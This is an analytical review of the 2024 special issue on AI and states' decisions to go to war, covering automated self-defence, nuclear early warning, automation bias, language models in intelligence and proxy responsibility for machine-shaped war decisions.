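# The 2024 special issue on AI and the decision to go to war (Australian Journal of International Affairs)

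## Why the editors turned from AI on the battlefield to the decision to start a war

In 2024 the Australian Journal of International Affairs published "Anticipating the Future of War: AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making", a special issue on how artificial intelligence could shape a state's decision to start a war. "Resort to force" here means a state's decision whether and when to begin a war or a military intervention. The guest editors were Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven E. Miller, who directs the International Security Program at Harvard's Belfer Center. Their short opening essay, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, introduces twelve articles by scholars of politics, law, philosophy, mathematics and several other fields. Mitja Sienknecht wrote one of the twelve and co-wrote another with Maurice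 Chiodo and Dennis Müller.

The issue grew out of a workshop at ANU on 29 and 30 June 2023, which the Australian Department of Defence funded through a two-year Strategic Policy Grant. ANU's *AI, Automated Systems, and Future Use-of-Force Decision Making* describes a wider project that was meant to produce policy recommendations and "capacity building" for Defence as well as publications. The articles reflect that practical purpose, with each author identifying a risk or an opportunity and asking what to do about it.

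### Rules for starting a war and rules for fighting one

*Jus ad bellum* is the set of legal and moral rules on when a state may go to war, while *jus in bello* governs how it may fight during a war. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force, with a few exceptions. The most important one here is self-defence against an armed attack, and even then the force must be necessary and proportionate.

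Proportionality shows why the distinction matters for software. A commander planning a single strike weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and armed forces already model that kind of damage. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, point out that a government deciding whether to fight needs a wider assessment, which weighs the overall harm to the other state against the aims of its own defence. They think an algorithm for this would have to be far more sophisticated than current military models, though it may be possible to build one.

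Up to 2023, most of the argument about military AI concerned the conduct of war. A United Nations expert group discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which were also the subject of a 2023 General Assembly resolution. Critics also turned to decision-support systems, which offer predictions or recommendations but leave decisions to people, after reports that Israel used such software to pick bombing targets in Gaza. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to their later collection, find the same narrow focus in the US-led Political Declaration on military AI that 51 states signed in November 2023. For legal reviews, the declaration specifies international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

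The editors' explanation for this gap is fairly convincing. The harm done by a program that advises a cabinet is less visible than a weapon's, because it comes only through what the cabinet then orders. The same program may also have harmless civilian uses. The deliberations are secret, and governments guard their freedom to decide on war. Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that no action follows unless a person decides on it.

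The two subjects do overlap. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) retells a newspaper's hypothetical about Estonian and Russian border patrols, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot classes the shots as an attack, and within a second both robots are firing at people. Deeks asks whether such machines could start a war, while most writers on autonomous weapons would ask how the machines should behave during one.

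Erskine and Miller call the resort to force a "relatively neglected" topic and name three earlier works as important exceptions. One is the legal article by Deeks and her co-authors, who believed theirs was the first project on the question. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame they ran with autonomous systems. *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, uses two survey experiments on US national security experts to study decisions in a crisis.

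The list could have been longer. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a RAND working group worried about commanders launching strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had been given wrong information. At about the time the issue appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was asking experts to think through a scenario in which an AI system advises the president during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Calling the subject "neglected" is fair given how much more has been written about weapons, but some work on it already existed.

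### Two routes into the decision

The editors confine themselves to technology that already exists and set aside stories about machines that take control. They see two ways this technology could affect decisions to resort to force.

One is decision support. Deeks and colleagues describe in some detail what the software would calculate. A government that fears an attack wants to know how likely it is that, say, the movement of missile launchers will end in violence. It then needs three more estimates:

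- the damage it will suffer if it waits and the attack comes;
- the damage it will cause if it strikes first and no attack was coming;
- the damage the enemy will inflict in return if it does strike first.

Health officials routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases. Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior politicians and military officers do this in as much detail before a war, and think using machine learning might lead them to.

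The other route is automated self-defence, in which a system selects and carries out an armed or cyber response to an attack. The most likely setting is cyber defence. Programmers would have to write code that classifies an incoming operation as an armed attack or something less, selects a response the law allows for that category, and keeps the response necessary and proportionate. This would all happen faster than a person could follow, so two states running such systems could be at war before anyone in either government noticed. Deeks and colleagues also describe how an enemy might exploit such a system by attacking through a third country's computers. The victim's system would hit back at that country, and the two could end up in a war that neither intended. The editors add a nuclear case, the Soviet "dead hand" launch system, which Russia reportedly still keeps for use if an enemy kills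 its leaders.

In 2024 Erskine and Miller described AI's actual role in war decisions as "limited and indirect" at most. Agencies use machine learning to collect and sort intelligence, and analysts use the results to write assessments for the people who decide. A leader can therefore depend on AI without ever seeing it. The editors acknowledge that AI has real benefits, since it can analyse vast quantities of data, find patterns that people cannot perceive and respond to an attack faster than people can. Deeks and colleagues go further, accepting that some algorithms may lead to more accurate and more defensible uses of force than today's.

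### How well the evidence supports "inevitable"

From this the editors, Erskine and Miller, conclude that AI will inevitably come to influence war decisions more directly, and probably soon. Deeks and her co-authors had already used the word "inevitable" in 2018. Erskine and Miller use it because AI already helps people make decisions about recruitment, insurance, medical diagnosis, welfare, policing and the risk that an offender will reoffend, and because states feel they must match what their rivals can do. They want scholars to study the risks while there is still time to reduce them.

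The analogy with other fields where AI has spread has an obvious weakness, because decisions about war offer far fewer past cases to learn from. A hospital has thousands of cases with known outcomes, but Deeks and colleagues say that states have generally recognised only a small number of incidents since 1945 as armed attacks, and that the circumstances differ so much that comparison may be useless. Warning signs can also mislead, since a government may mass troops as a bluff. Deeks and colleagues call predicting an attack "far from straightforward" and suggest that states may need to hold off until they have enough data.

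But this objection is about how well the software would work, and governments can adopt software that works badly. The objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2018, because people can now ask a large language model for advice without first training it on a table of past wars.

Rivalry is a better argument for automated self-defence than for decision support. In a cyber exchange, the side that waits for a person's permission may lose before the permission arrives. A cabinet that spends months debating an invasion gains much less from speed, although it might still want better forecasts than its enemy has. Nuclear weapons make an awkward case for the editors here. A fully automatic response would make retaliation more certain, which in principle strengthens deterrence, and yet their own 2026 introduction reports that governments have rejected the idea. President Biden and President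 Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. So competition does not always win. (The agreement leaves plenty of room for AI to advise those humans, as the editors are quick to say.)

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is the obvious test of whether leaders would listen, but the uses of AI reported here were all in the conduct of the war. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform, helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.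 The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that such systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory.

According to an analysis in the online journal Just Security, the intelligence system "introduced friction" into the decision to begin the war, and the president chose whichever account reduced it. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, likewise finds that US intelligence agencies had little influence on the White House. AI used in intelligence analysis cannot matter much to a leader who ignores the analysis. But this evidence covers only one president, and because these deliberations are secret, outsiders would probably not know if a leader had consulted an AI system.

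Senior officers seem neither eager to use AI nor hostile to it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic deliberations. They trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight.

In 2026 Erskine and Miller still call direct use "imminent and inevitable", but in the same article they concede that their proposal "remains speculative". They add a third reason, which is that technology companies now supply language models to defence agencies with promises of better decisions, so AI advice on war has become part of a business model. This is good evidence that companies are supplying the tools. "Likely" seems about right for intelligence analysis and cyber defence. The editors have also shown that a cabinet could ask a machine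 whether to go to war and why it might want to, but they have not yet shown a case of one doing so.

### The four complications

The problem would be worth studying even if the forecast were weaker, because a moderate chance of a mistaken war still deserves some attention. For the 2023 workshop, Erskine and Miller sorted the likely difficulties into four groups, which they call complications.

**Displaced human judgement.** Deterrence depends on each government's sense of what people on the other side will fear or tolerate. A rival cannot count on forbearance from a machine that matches responses to circumstances. The machine also acts too quickly for second thoughts, and it may miss a signal meant to calm things down. In an example Deeks has since offered, which the editors cite in 2026, an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot tell what a warning shot is for, and the encounter escalates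 into war.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. *Algorithmic Stability*, an account of crisis simulations that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023, reports that varying the level of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. The results are compatible because the CSIS games examined how people plan when they are unsure how much AI a rival has, while the escalation in RAND's game came from machines that were already acting.

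**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a computer's output without questioning it. A minister who sees a system's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of attack, for example, might stop asking the analysts what the figure leaves out, and errors then get through. Over time people also lose the skill of judging for themselves, including on moral questions, and may begin to treat the machine as the one responsible.

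The editors cite a body of studies in support, but the military evidence is thinner and mixed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than a comparable sample of the public. In a study by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, experts were less willing to take military action when AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence. The opposite error is to trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew overruled it.

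None of these subjects was a head of government in a crisis, and the cadets' task was targeting. Better software may not prevent these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of them when the system is consistently accurate.

A state that goes to war owes its citizens and other states a justification, but it is often hard to know how a machine-learning system reached its output. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq could reassess the government's stated reasons. Had the case for war rested on a model's threat score, the inquiry might have found no reasons behind the number. Governments have always kept secrets about war, as Deeks and colleagues say, but a government that relied on such a score would be unable to explain its decision even if it wanted to. They add that if programmers can build systems that explain their recommendations, a state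 might be able to account for its decision better than it can now.

Large bureaucracies already distort information and compete with one another, and the editors expect AI to make this worse by disrupting decision processes and chains of command. Unlike automation bias, which affects individual users, this problem affects whole ministries and intelligence services. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence, and in 2026 Erskine and Miller imagined several of them building their own AI systems. A president in a nuclear crisis could then receive competing AI assessments with no way to choose between them. Merging them into a single recommendation might not help, because it might include only the points on which the systems agreed.

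## What the contributors expect from AI in war decisions

Eight of the twelve articles examine how AI would affect the decision to go to war, and their authors disagree about whether it would make war more likely. They also consider different kinds of AI. Ashley Deeks writes about systems that return fire without human approval, Karina Vold about software that helps a person remember and plan, and Sarah Logan about large language models. Erskine later summarised every article for the Australian government in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* and added each author's recommendations. Several authors had written another paper by then, so some of the recommendations are slightly newer than the 2024 arguments.

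### Whether a leader may delegate war to a machine

Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes that states may come to think that only automated self-defence can protect them against hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks, or "hyperwar". Her article, *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, examines whether a leader may lawfully automate self-defence.

American presidents have long delegated war powers. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks notes that President Eisenhower authorised seven military officials to launch nuclear weapons, and that more recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without asking them first. She suggests that an autonomous system may in effect be another delegate. One example is a nuclear command system that determines autonomously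 when to launch against what appears to be an imminent attack. In another, cyber defences respond to an attack on a military base by activating code already planted in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage.

Deeks asks whether the US Constitution allows the president to delegate such decisions even to human officials, whether Congress may limit these delegations and, if it may not, whether it can at least require the president to report them. Delegation can weaken civilian command and hide who made the decision, and the delegate may do something the president would not have wanted. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a longer law review article on the same problem, adds that junior officials are generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns. A machine would presumably be less sensitive still, and it cannot consult the White House when something seems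 odd.

Deeks writes that autonomy "may effectively constitute" a delegation, and that any state planning a system that can fire autonomously should first check it against its own law. One could object that if the president approves the conditions under which a system fires, the president has arguably made the decision in advance and the system only carries it out. This objection holds for a simple rule but is weaker for a system that has to judge whether an attack is imminent, because that judgement is most of what the president would have been deciding.

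She wants Congress to legislate for strong oversight. In Erskine's policy report, she also asks defence officials to press senior leaders for clear instructions on when anyone may delegate the use of force to an autonomous system. She adds that states should hesitate to use a system that is no more accurate than a person, since adversaries may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's.

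The constitutional argument would apply however good the technology became, because even a flawless system would need a lawful grant of power. Better systems could meet the accuracy condition, but with so few past attacks to test against, it is hard to see how a government could show that its system had met it.

### Early warning and empathy in a nuclear crisis

Benjamin Zala of Monash University considers nuclear weapons, where delegating decisions to AI would matter most. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A government that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to fire first. According to ANU's *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?* (2023), Zala thinks one can judge AI's effect only alongside the growing importance of strategic non-nuclear weapons, which include precise conventional missiles, missile defences and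 anti-satellite weapons. These can threaten a nuclear arsenal or the satellites that protect it, and they make signals between enemies harder to interpret.

Zala sees two ways AI would strengthen the incentive to strike first. A state could automate the use of its weapons, nuclear or otherwise, and take people out of the decision. Or it could leave people in charge and give them threat assessments from an AI early-warning system. Either way, the state loses some of the human caution that may lead an officer to wait when he or she half suspects a false alarm. An automated system will act once it has classified a signal as an attack, and a leader may be less inclined to wait after reading an assessment that rates an attack as highly likely.

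A promise to keep a human in the loop addresses only automated launch, so the early-warning half of Zala's argument is probably more important. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses less confidence in the promise, because automation might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground.

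Horowitz (2026) gives a reason to expect that. The less a nuclear state trusts its second-strike forces, the more likely it is to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. If so, the weapons on Zala's list make arsenals look vulnerable and so push states towards riskier automation. Automation may also bring a strategic advantage. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats could be more credible because they reduced human control.

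Zala does not want states to keep AI out of nuclear forces altogether. Pattern recognition can detect anomalies, which could make a state more confident that its weapons would survive an attack. On Horowitz's reasoning, that would also reduce the temptation to automate. Zala would give priority to research on calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack and on verifying arms control agreements. (Similar techniques might help an enemy find hidden launchers, so the benefit could easily go the other way.)

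His main remedy is to limit what governments use AI-assisted warning data for. He would extend risk assessments beyond launch orders to early warning and non-nuclear weapons, including those of non-nuclear allies such as Australia. He also recommends unilateral moratoriums, information exchanges and informal talks on red lines.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gives leaders longer to decide. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it to question the warning, and Zala fears that people would question it less. Better systems would not clearly remove this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where Horowitz makes his case, warns that improved capabilities may make some systems safer and lead to overconfidence in others. Lin, in *Artificial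 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), considers some of the nuclear risks inherent in machine learning. Zala's argument therefore rests only partly on the faults of the systems available in 2023.

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think AI could strengthen leaders' "security dilemma sensibility" in nuclear crises. In a security dilemma, one state arms itself to feel safe and thereby frightens another. A leader with this sensibility is open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that the leader's own actions helped to cause it. AI could search historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, and Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* adds that it could help decipher multiple motives from an unemotional point of view.

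Holmes and Wheeler use thought experiments on two Cold War episodes to explore how AI might help leaders in a crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Holmes and Wheeler conclude that AI could help reduce misperceptions in such crises and help leaders respond with the adversary's fears in mind.

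Able Archer is the harder case for them. Much of the evidence of Soviet fear was secret, and a program in a NATO headquarters could have used only the information NATO had. Anyone who repeats the exercise today also knows that the fear mattered, which makes the right pattern much easier to spot. Any adviser, human or machine, would face these problems, so they limit what the thought experiments can show but don't refute the proposal.

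Kenneth Payne, whose view appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that AI's reliance on pattern recognition makes it poorly suited to tasks that need empathy, and that a machine programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. The second argument applies only to machines built on that assumption, which a language model does not need. Holmes and Wheeler partly agree with his wider point, since they say AI cannot feel fear or trust. But AI may not need to feel fear to suggest that an opponent is afraid. Trust is different because leaders build it with each other, often face to face, and an adviser cannot do that for them.

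Holmes and Wheeler reject letting AI run nuclear command and control. They want human oversight and direct communication between leaders, and they warn that relying too much on data could depersonalise diplomacy. They call for a "balance" between human and machine but say little about where it lies.

Holmes and Wheeler's disagreement with Zala is limited, because Zala is mostly concerned with whether an attack is happening, while they are concerned with why an enemy is behaving as it is. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days, which left time for advice about Soviet motives, but a missile warning may leave only minutes. One could reasonably want AI's help in judging motives and still distrust it to identify an attack. *Surviving the Unmanageable* argues that the conditions that kept the Cold War crises under control do not simply carry over to today's. It proposes building security dilemma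 sensibility before a crisis begins, which would also be a better time to test whether the software is good at it.

### Whether AI would make leaders think better

Vold, of the University of Toronto, thinks scholars have paid too little attention to AI that makes no decisions of its own. Her examples include translators and ChatGPT, which do part of a mental task and leave the rest to the user. Vold argues in *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* that such tools can improve a decision maker's memory, attention, planning, communication, logical reasoning, self-control and "mind-modelling", the ability to work out what someone else thinks or wants. People have limited amounts of all these abilities, and deciding whether to go to war requires a lot of them.

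Vold argues that states that use AI tools well will gain an advantage over those that do not. This does not mean there will be fewer wars. A government that plans better may find flaws in a bad plan and drop it, or it may produce a plan good enough to tempt it into fighting. Vold's argument that the tools can improve thinking does not show which is more likely.

In Erskine's report she argues that regulators should cover these less conspicuous systems as well as autonomous weapons, because users may lose mental and moral abilities and become open to new kinds of influence. Tools that monitor how people think in order to help them can come to be used to surveil and manipulate them. She also asks for continual monitoring, because once a tool becomes part of how someone thinks, a change to the software changes that person's thinking and an outage can impair it. This would also be true of a much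 better assistant than any available in 2023, and probably more so, because people would rely on it more.

Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen thinks the usual worry about lost skill is valid but too narrow. In *Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war* (2024), he argues that AI also endangers wisdom. He defines a tragic view of violence as an awareness that force has limits and unpredictable results, and that the people who use it are fallible. He later described this view as recognising "the inescapable limits of foresight" and the dangers of unchecked ambition. He says the "speed, inflexibility, and false confidence" of decisions made with algorithms dull this awareness, and he expects more unwise and immoral wars as a result.

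Not every machine has all three faults. A cabinet could take a month to consider advice that a computer produced in a second. Inflexibility was a fairer charge against older predictive software than against language models, which can consider situations nobody programmed. Designers may also be able to make systems report their uncertainty more accurately. But as Renic argues, war itself is unpredictable, and no amount of computing can tell a government for certain how an enemy and its allies will respond. A government may be more willing to forget this when it has a numerical estimate.

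Renic's argument looks weaker when leaders who use AI are compared with leaders who have none. Governments have often started wars in the false belief that they would be short. Supporters of AI hope it could correct some of these human failings, and the Centre for Military Studies' *CMS Researcher publishes new article* (2024) mentions groupthink as one of them. A planning tool like the one Vold describes could list twenty ways an invasion might go wrong. Renic would probably answer that reading such a list is different from feeling its weight. That is true, but a leader who lacks that feeling might still be better off with the list.

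As a remedy, he wants governments to leave some slack in their procedures so that people can improvise when conditions change. He compares a fully optimised process with the "just in time" supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. He also wants tests for "suffocation points", where people can no longer exercise meaningful control. Virtual reality exercises could speed up or slow down a simulated decision and show how its quality changes, which would let researchers measure at least part of what he describes in philosophical terms.

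Pelopidas and Renic (2024) argue that people now apply the idea of tragedy too freely to nuclear weapons and drones, which makes solvable problems look like hopeless dilemmas and accountable officials look like powerless observers. The same could happen with AI in decisions to go to war if a government blamed the uncertainty of war for a mistake that its own checks should have caught.

### What language models add to intelligence

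Logan, a scholar of international relations at ANU, doubts that language models will have the right kind of information for intelligence analysis. In *Tell Me What You Don’t Know* (2024), she argues that such analysis inherently suffers from "information scarcity" and "epistemic scarcity", and that language models would make both worse.

Intelligence agencies face information scarcity, or a lack of data, because private companies collect most of the text needed to build a language model and have little commercial reason to cooperate with them. This makes it hard for an agency to build its own model. If it buys data from a vendor, it cannot easily check whether the data is credible or whether outsiders could have tampered with it.

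Epistemic scarcity is a limit on what anyone could learn from the data, even if an agency had it. Much of the data comes only from the internet, and English dominates it. A model trained on this data may write fluently about a foreign government whose important debates take place in private and in another language. Logan thinks this limits the model's ability to produce truthful judgements for a decision on war. She adds that Western governments are at a disadvantage because authoritarian ones, such as China's and Russia's, can get data from private companies more easily.

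In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Intelligence*, Dover describes the problem as too much information rather than too little. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency can have far too much text and still know little about what a foreign leader intends. Dover also shares Logan's concern about interference, and considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries.

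Her warning matters more if language models do part of the analysis. According to an article the CIA (2026) published in June, earlier technology mostly changed what went into analysis, such as the amount of data, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can propose hypotheses and write the narrative. A gap in its training material could then go straight into an assessment, where a minister would have little chance of spotting it.

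Some of Logan's argument is out of date. Agencies can now buy language models, so they have less need to build their own, and the share of English in the training data could fall. But buying a model does not tell an agency what data it was trained on. And some of what a government most wants to know before a war, such as whether an enemy leader is bluffing, may not be written down anywhere. If so, no machine could work it out, and human analysts have often failed to.

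In Erskine's report, Logan asks Australia to decide whether it will buy language models, build them or do both, and to set common purchasing rules for the agencies involved. She wants data markets regulated through alliances, and a shared testing ground where agencies could try tools before buying them. She also opposes exempting the national security sector from wider government discussions of AI safety. She says ethical use includes "well-informed, sceptical use".

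### Lost skills and the limits of transparency

Osonde Osoba, a researcher with ties to RAND and LinkedIn, is the contributor who argues most directly that the others are worrying about the wrong things. He treats the institutions that decide on war as complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts that adjust to one another, and AI as a large shock to them. After comparing these institutions with other complex systems that remain stable, he concludes that two popular aims, preventing the loss of human skills and making algorithms transparent, may be "unnecessary or counterproductive".

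Osoba argues that deskilling comes with useful specialisation. When a machine takes over one task, people get worse at it, but they can concentrate on something else, and the team as a whole may decide better. He also expects a benefit from "cognitive diversity", since people and machines process information differently. An enemy could exploit the same difference to corrupt the flow of information, so he recommends research on how to use cognitive diversity well and regular exercises in which a "red team" looks for blind spots.

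Specialisation works best when somebody notices a specialist's failure. A factory finds out quickly, but a government may learn that its threat assessment was wrong only after it has started a war. Dover writes that the analyst's role is shifting towards finding the machine's errors, which is a specialisation in Osoba's sense. But finding errors in an assessment probably takes much of the skill needed to write one, so Osoba's defence looks stronger for routine work, such as sorting satellite images, than for the final judgement about an enemy's intentions.

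Experience with AI need not make people uncritical of it. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, some of which involves making decisions with AI, may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, though they cannot prove it. That suggests such training is worthwhile. Osoba's general point about specialisation applies to any machine good enough to take over a task, but how much skill people should keep depends on how often the machine is wrong.

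Osoba and Bianca Baggiarini, then at ANU, both doubt that explaining the algorithm would solve the problem of opacity. Osoba argues that a technical account of how a model reached its output does not make anyone accountable for acting on it. People are opaque too, and governments hold officials responsible without knowing exactly how they reason. In later work for the project, Osoba proposes a governance programme that builds a culture of accountability without slowing decisions too much.

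Baggiarini (2024) goes further and raises a political objection. She accepts that AI widens what armed forces can see and know, but argues that the same way of reasoning hides things through "in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation". Roughly, some things become more visible while others drop out of sight, and the decision is spread over so many people and programs that nobody's part in it is clear. Opening up the code would not change this. She concludes that AI-enabled decisions on war are likely to undermine democratic legitimacy. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2024), a conference abstract on the same subject, she reasons that democratic norms need "multiplicity and struggle", which a demand for precise and efficient answers tends to cut short.

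Baggiarini's argument would apply even to a perfectly explainable machine, so better interpretability research would not answer it. But it may also apply to governments that have no such machine. She says these practices already define American-led war-making, which makes it hard to tell how much damage AI would add. In Erskine's report, Baggiarini calls for social and political as well as technical transparency, a stronger commitment to international law, and more diplomacy to counter militarisation.

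That request is easier to accept than the claim that wanting technical transparency is misguided. If a system predicts an attack because it misclassified a holiday convoy as a troop movement, an explanation could let an analyst catch the error before a cabinet acts on the prediction. Neither Osoba nor Baggiarini gives a good reason to go without such explanations.

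## Who answers for a war decision shaped by a machine

An explanation may let an analyst catch an error, but some errors will still get through. The issue's remaining four articles are about who is responsible when that happens and who should have been involved beforehand.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state has a system which assesses a rival's military movements and warns of attacks. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet cases. Before the system has looked at anything, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 cases it would produce these results:

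| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No attack coming | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The alarm sounds 1,098 times and an attack is coming in 99 of those cases, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of attack. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same result: (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09. About ten in eleven alarms would be false because attacks are so rare, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate.

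The answer depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 chance of attack before the alarm. In a crisis where that chance was already 1 in 10, the same alarm would mean about a 92% chance of attack. Nobody can look up the chance before the alarm, so someone in the government has to estimate it.

Suppose the alarm sounds and the leader, taking "99%" to be the chance of an attack, orders a strike when no attack was coming. The leader gave the order, but on advice that looked nearly certain. The engineers built what the contract asked for, and it makes no sense to put the system on trial.

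### How a machine's advice can make war seem permissible

In her own contribution, *Before Algorithmic Armageddon*, Erskine argues that decision-support systems can weaken what she calls norms of restraint, the legal and moral rules that limit when a state may go to war. She attributes this to people misunderstanding both the tool and its output.

Misunderstanding the tool leads to the "risk of misplaced responsibility", in which users treat the system as an agent that can itself bear responsibility. In the example, the leader may half believe that the system made the judgement and that a mistaken strike would be partly its fault, which makes the order easier to give. Erskine considers this an error because machines, at least so far, are not moral agents, meaning agents that others can expect to carry out duties and can blame for failing to do so. She holds that people and institutions such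 as states are.

Erskine and Miller think language models have made the error more tempting, because the models seem to deliberate and reflect on their own answers. In their view the models do neither, and a leader who thinks otherwise may feel "off the moral hook". Someone who thinks more highly of the models can still accept the conclusion, because even a program that reasons well cannot lose office or stand trial for a war.

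The "risk of predicted permissibility" comes from the system's output. Whether a strike would count as self-defence depends on several uncertain judgements about the future, and the output can make them look like a single settled fact. When the leader in the example hears "99%", an unprovoked strike starts to look like self-defence. Even the correct figure of 9% would not show whether diplomacy could still prevent an enemy attack, or whether the planned strike was proportionate.

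Erskine thinks governments may comply less with the norms while still professing them, often sincerely. A leader who thinks responsibility lies with the machine feels less bound to comply, and one who trusts its prediction starts to see self-defence in a strike that would once have looked like aggression. If other states do not object to the strike, another government can cite it as a precedent.

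All this is a forecast about behaviour, and false certainty can arise without a computer. Britain's Iraq inquiry found that the government had presented the threat from Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty, using intelligence supplied by human analysts. A machine may add to the problem by producing a number that ministers find harder to question than an analyst.

Both risks are misunderstandings, so the remedies that follow from Erskine's argument are largely about what leaders know of the tool and what it shows them. A display reading "about 1 in 11, if the prior chance was 1 in 1,000" would address much of the second risk but less of the first, because a leader who understands the odds may still welcome something to blame. In 2026, Erskine and Miller also called for regulation to cover "the cognitive pipeline through which war decisions are shaped", but did not say whom it should bind.

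### Sienknecht's proxy responsibility

Sienknecht, of the European University Viadrina, starts from the possibility that nobody is properly to blame for the strike. Much of the debate about such responsibility gaps, which Oimann maps in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2022), has concerned autonomous weapons. In the standard case, a commander switches on a weapon that later kills the wrong person. Those who see a gap here rely on two conditions, which Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. Roughly, people are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could know enough about it. With a complex AI system, perhaps nobody meets both conditions.

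Sienknecht applies this to the decision to start a war. A machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear responsibility. It is also opaque, so an inquiry may not be able to trace bad advice to a particular person's mistake. A war decision also passes through many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, which AIhub describes as the tendency of responsibility in complex organisations to spread so widely that no individual seems accountable. In *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), a conference paper on the same subject as her article, Sienknecht calls it ethically unacceptable to use lethal violence when no responsible subject can be blamed for wrongdoing.

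Sienknecht's answer is proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or of a machine, that cannot bear responsibility for them. She defines it most clearly in a later work, *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, uses "proxy" differently, for cases such as a landlord who sells a house through an estate agent. The agent acts for the landlord, and Garcia-Godinez bases responsibility on the fact that both intentionally take part. Sienknecht's proxy answers for the machine but does not act for it, and may never have intended anything it did. The proxy's responsibility must therefore have another basis, most plausibly a role that the person has accepted.

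She looks for these people in the political, military and economic structures around the system. In the example, the minister who approved the system might answer for the decision to rely on it, the officer who runs the warning centre for how the alarm reached the leader, and a named executive at the manufacturer for the error rates. All of them would know what they were responsible for before the first alarm. This is probably the idea's most useful feature, because an officer who expects to answer for false alarms has a strong reason to ask how many there will be.

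Sienknecht argues that the more autonomy a machine has, the denser this web must become. When the system only advises, the order can at least be traced to a leader. If it fires by itself, there is no such order, so responsibility depends on earlier choices about what counts as an attack, how much testing is enough and who may switch the system off. Someone must answer for each of those choices, or the responsibility gap reopens there.

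A web of duties can easily go unfulfilled. In a later article in the editors' 2026 issue, Sienknecht proposes that states include an "AI oversight body" in their process for deciding on war. The body would only advise, and the decision would stay with those who make it now. The body is meant to create the conditions in which individuals can properly take on proxy responsibility. Decision-support systems draw less scrutiny than weapons do, so an internal body might be the only check on many of them.

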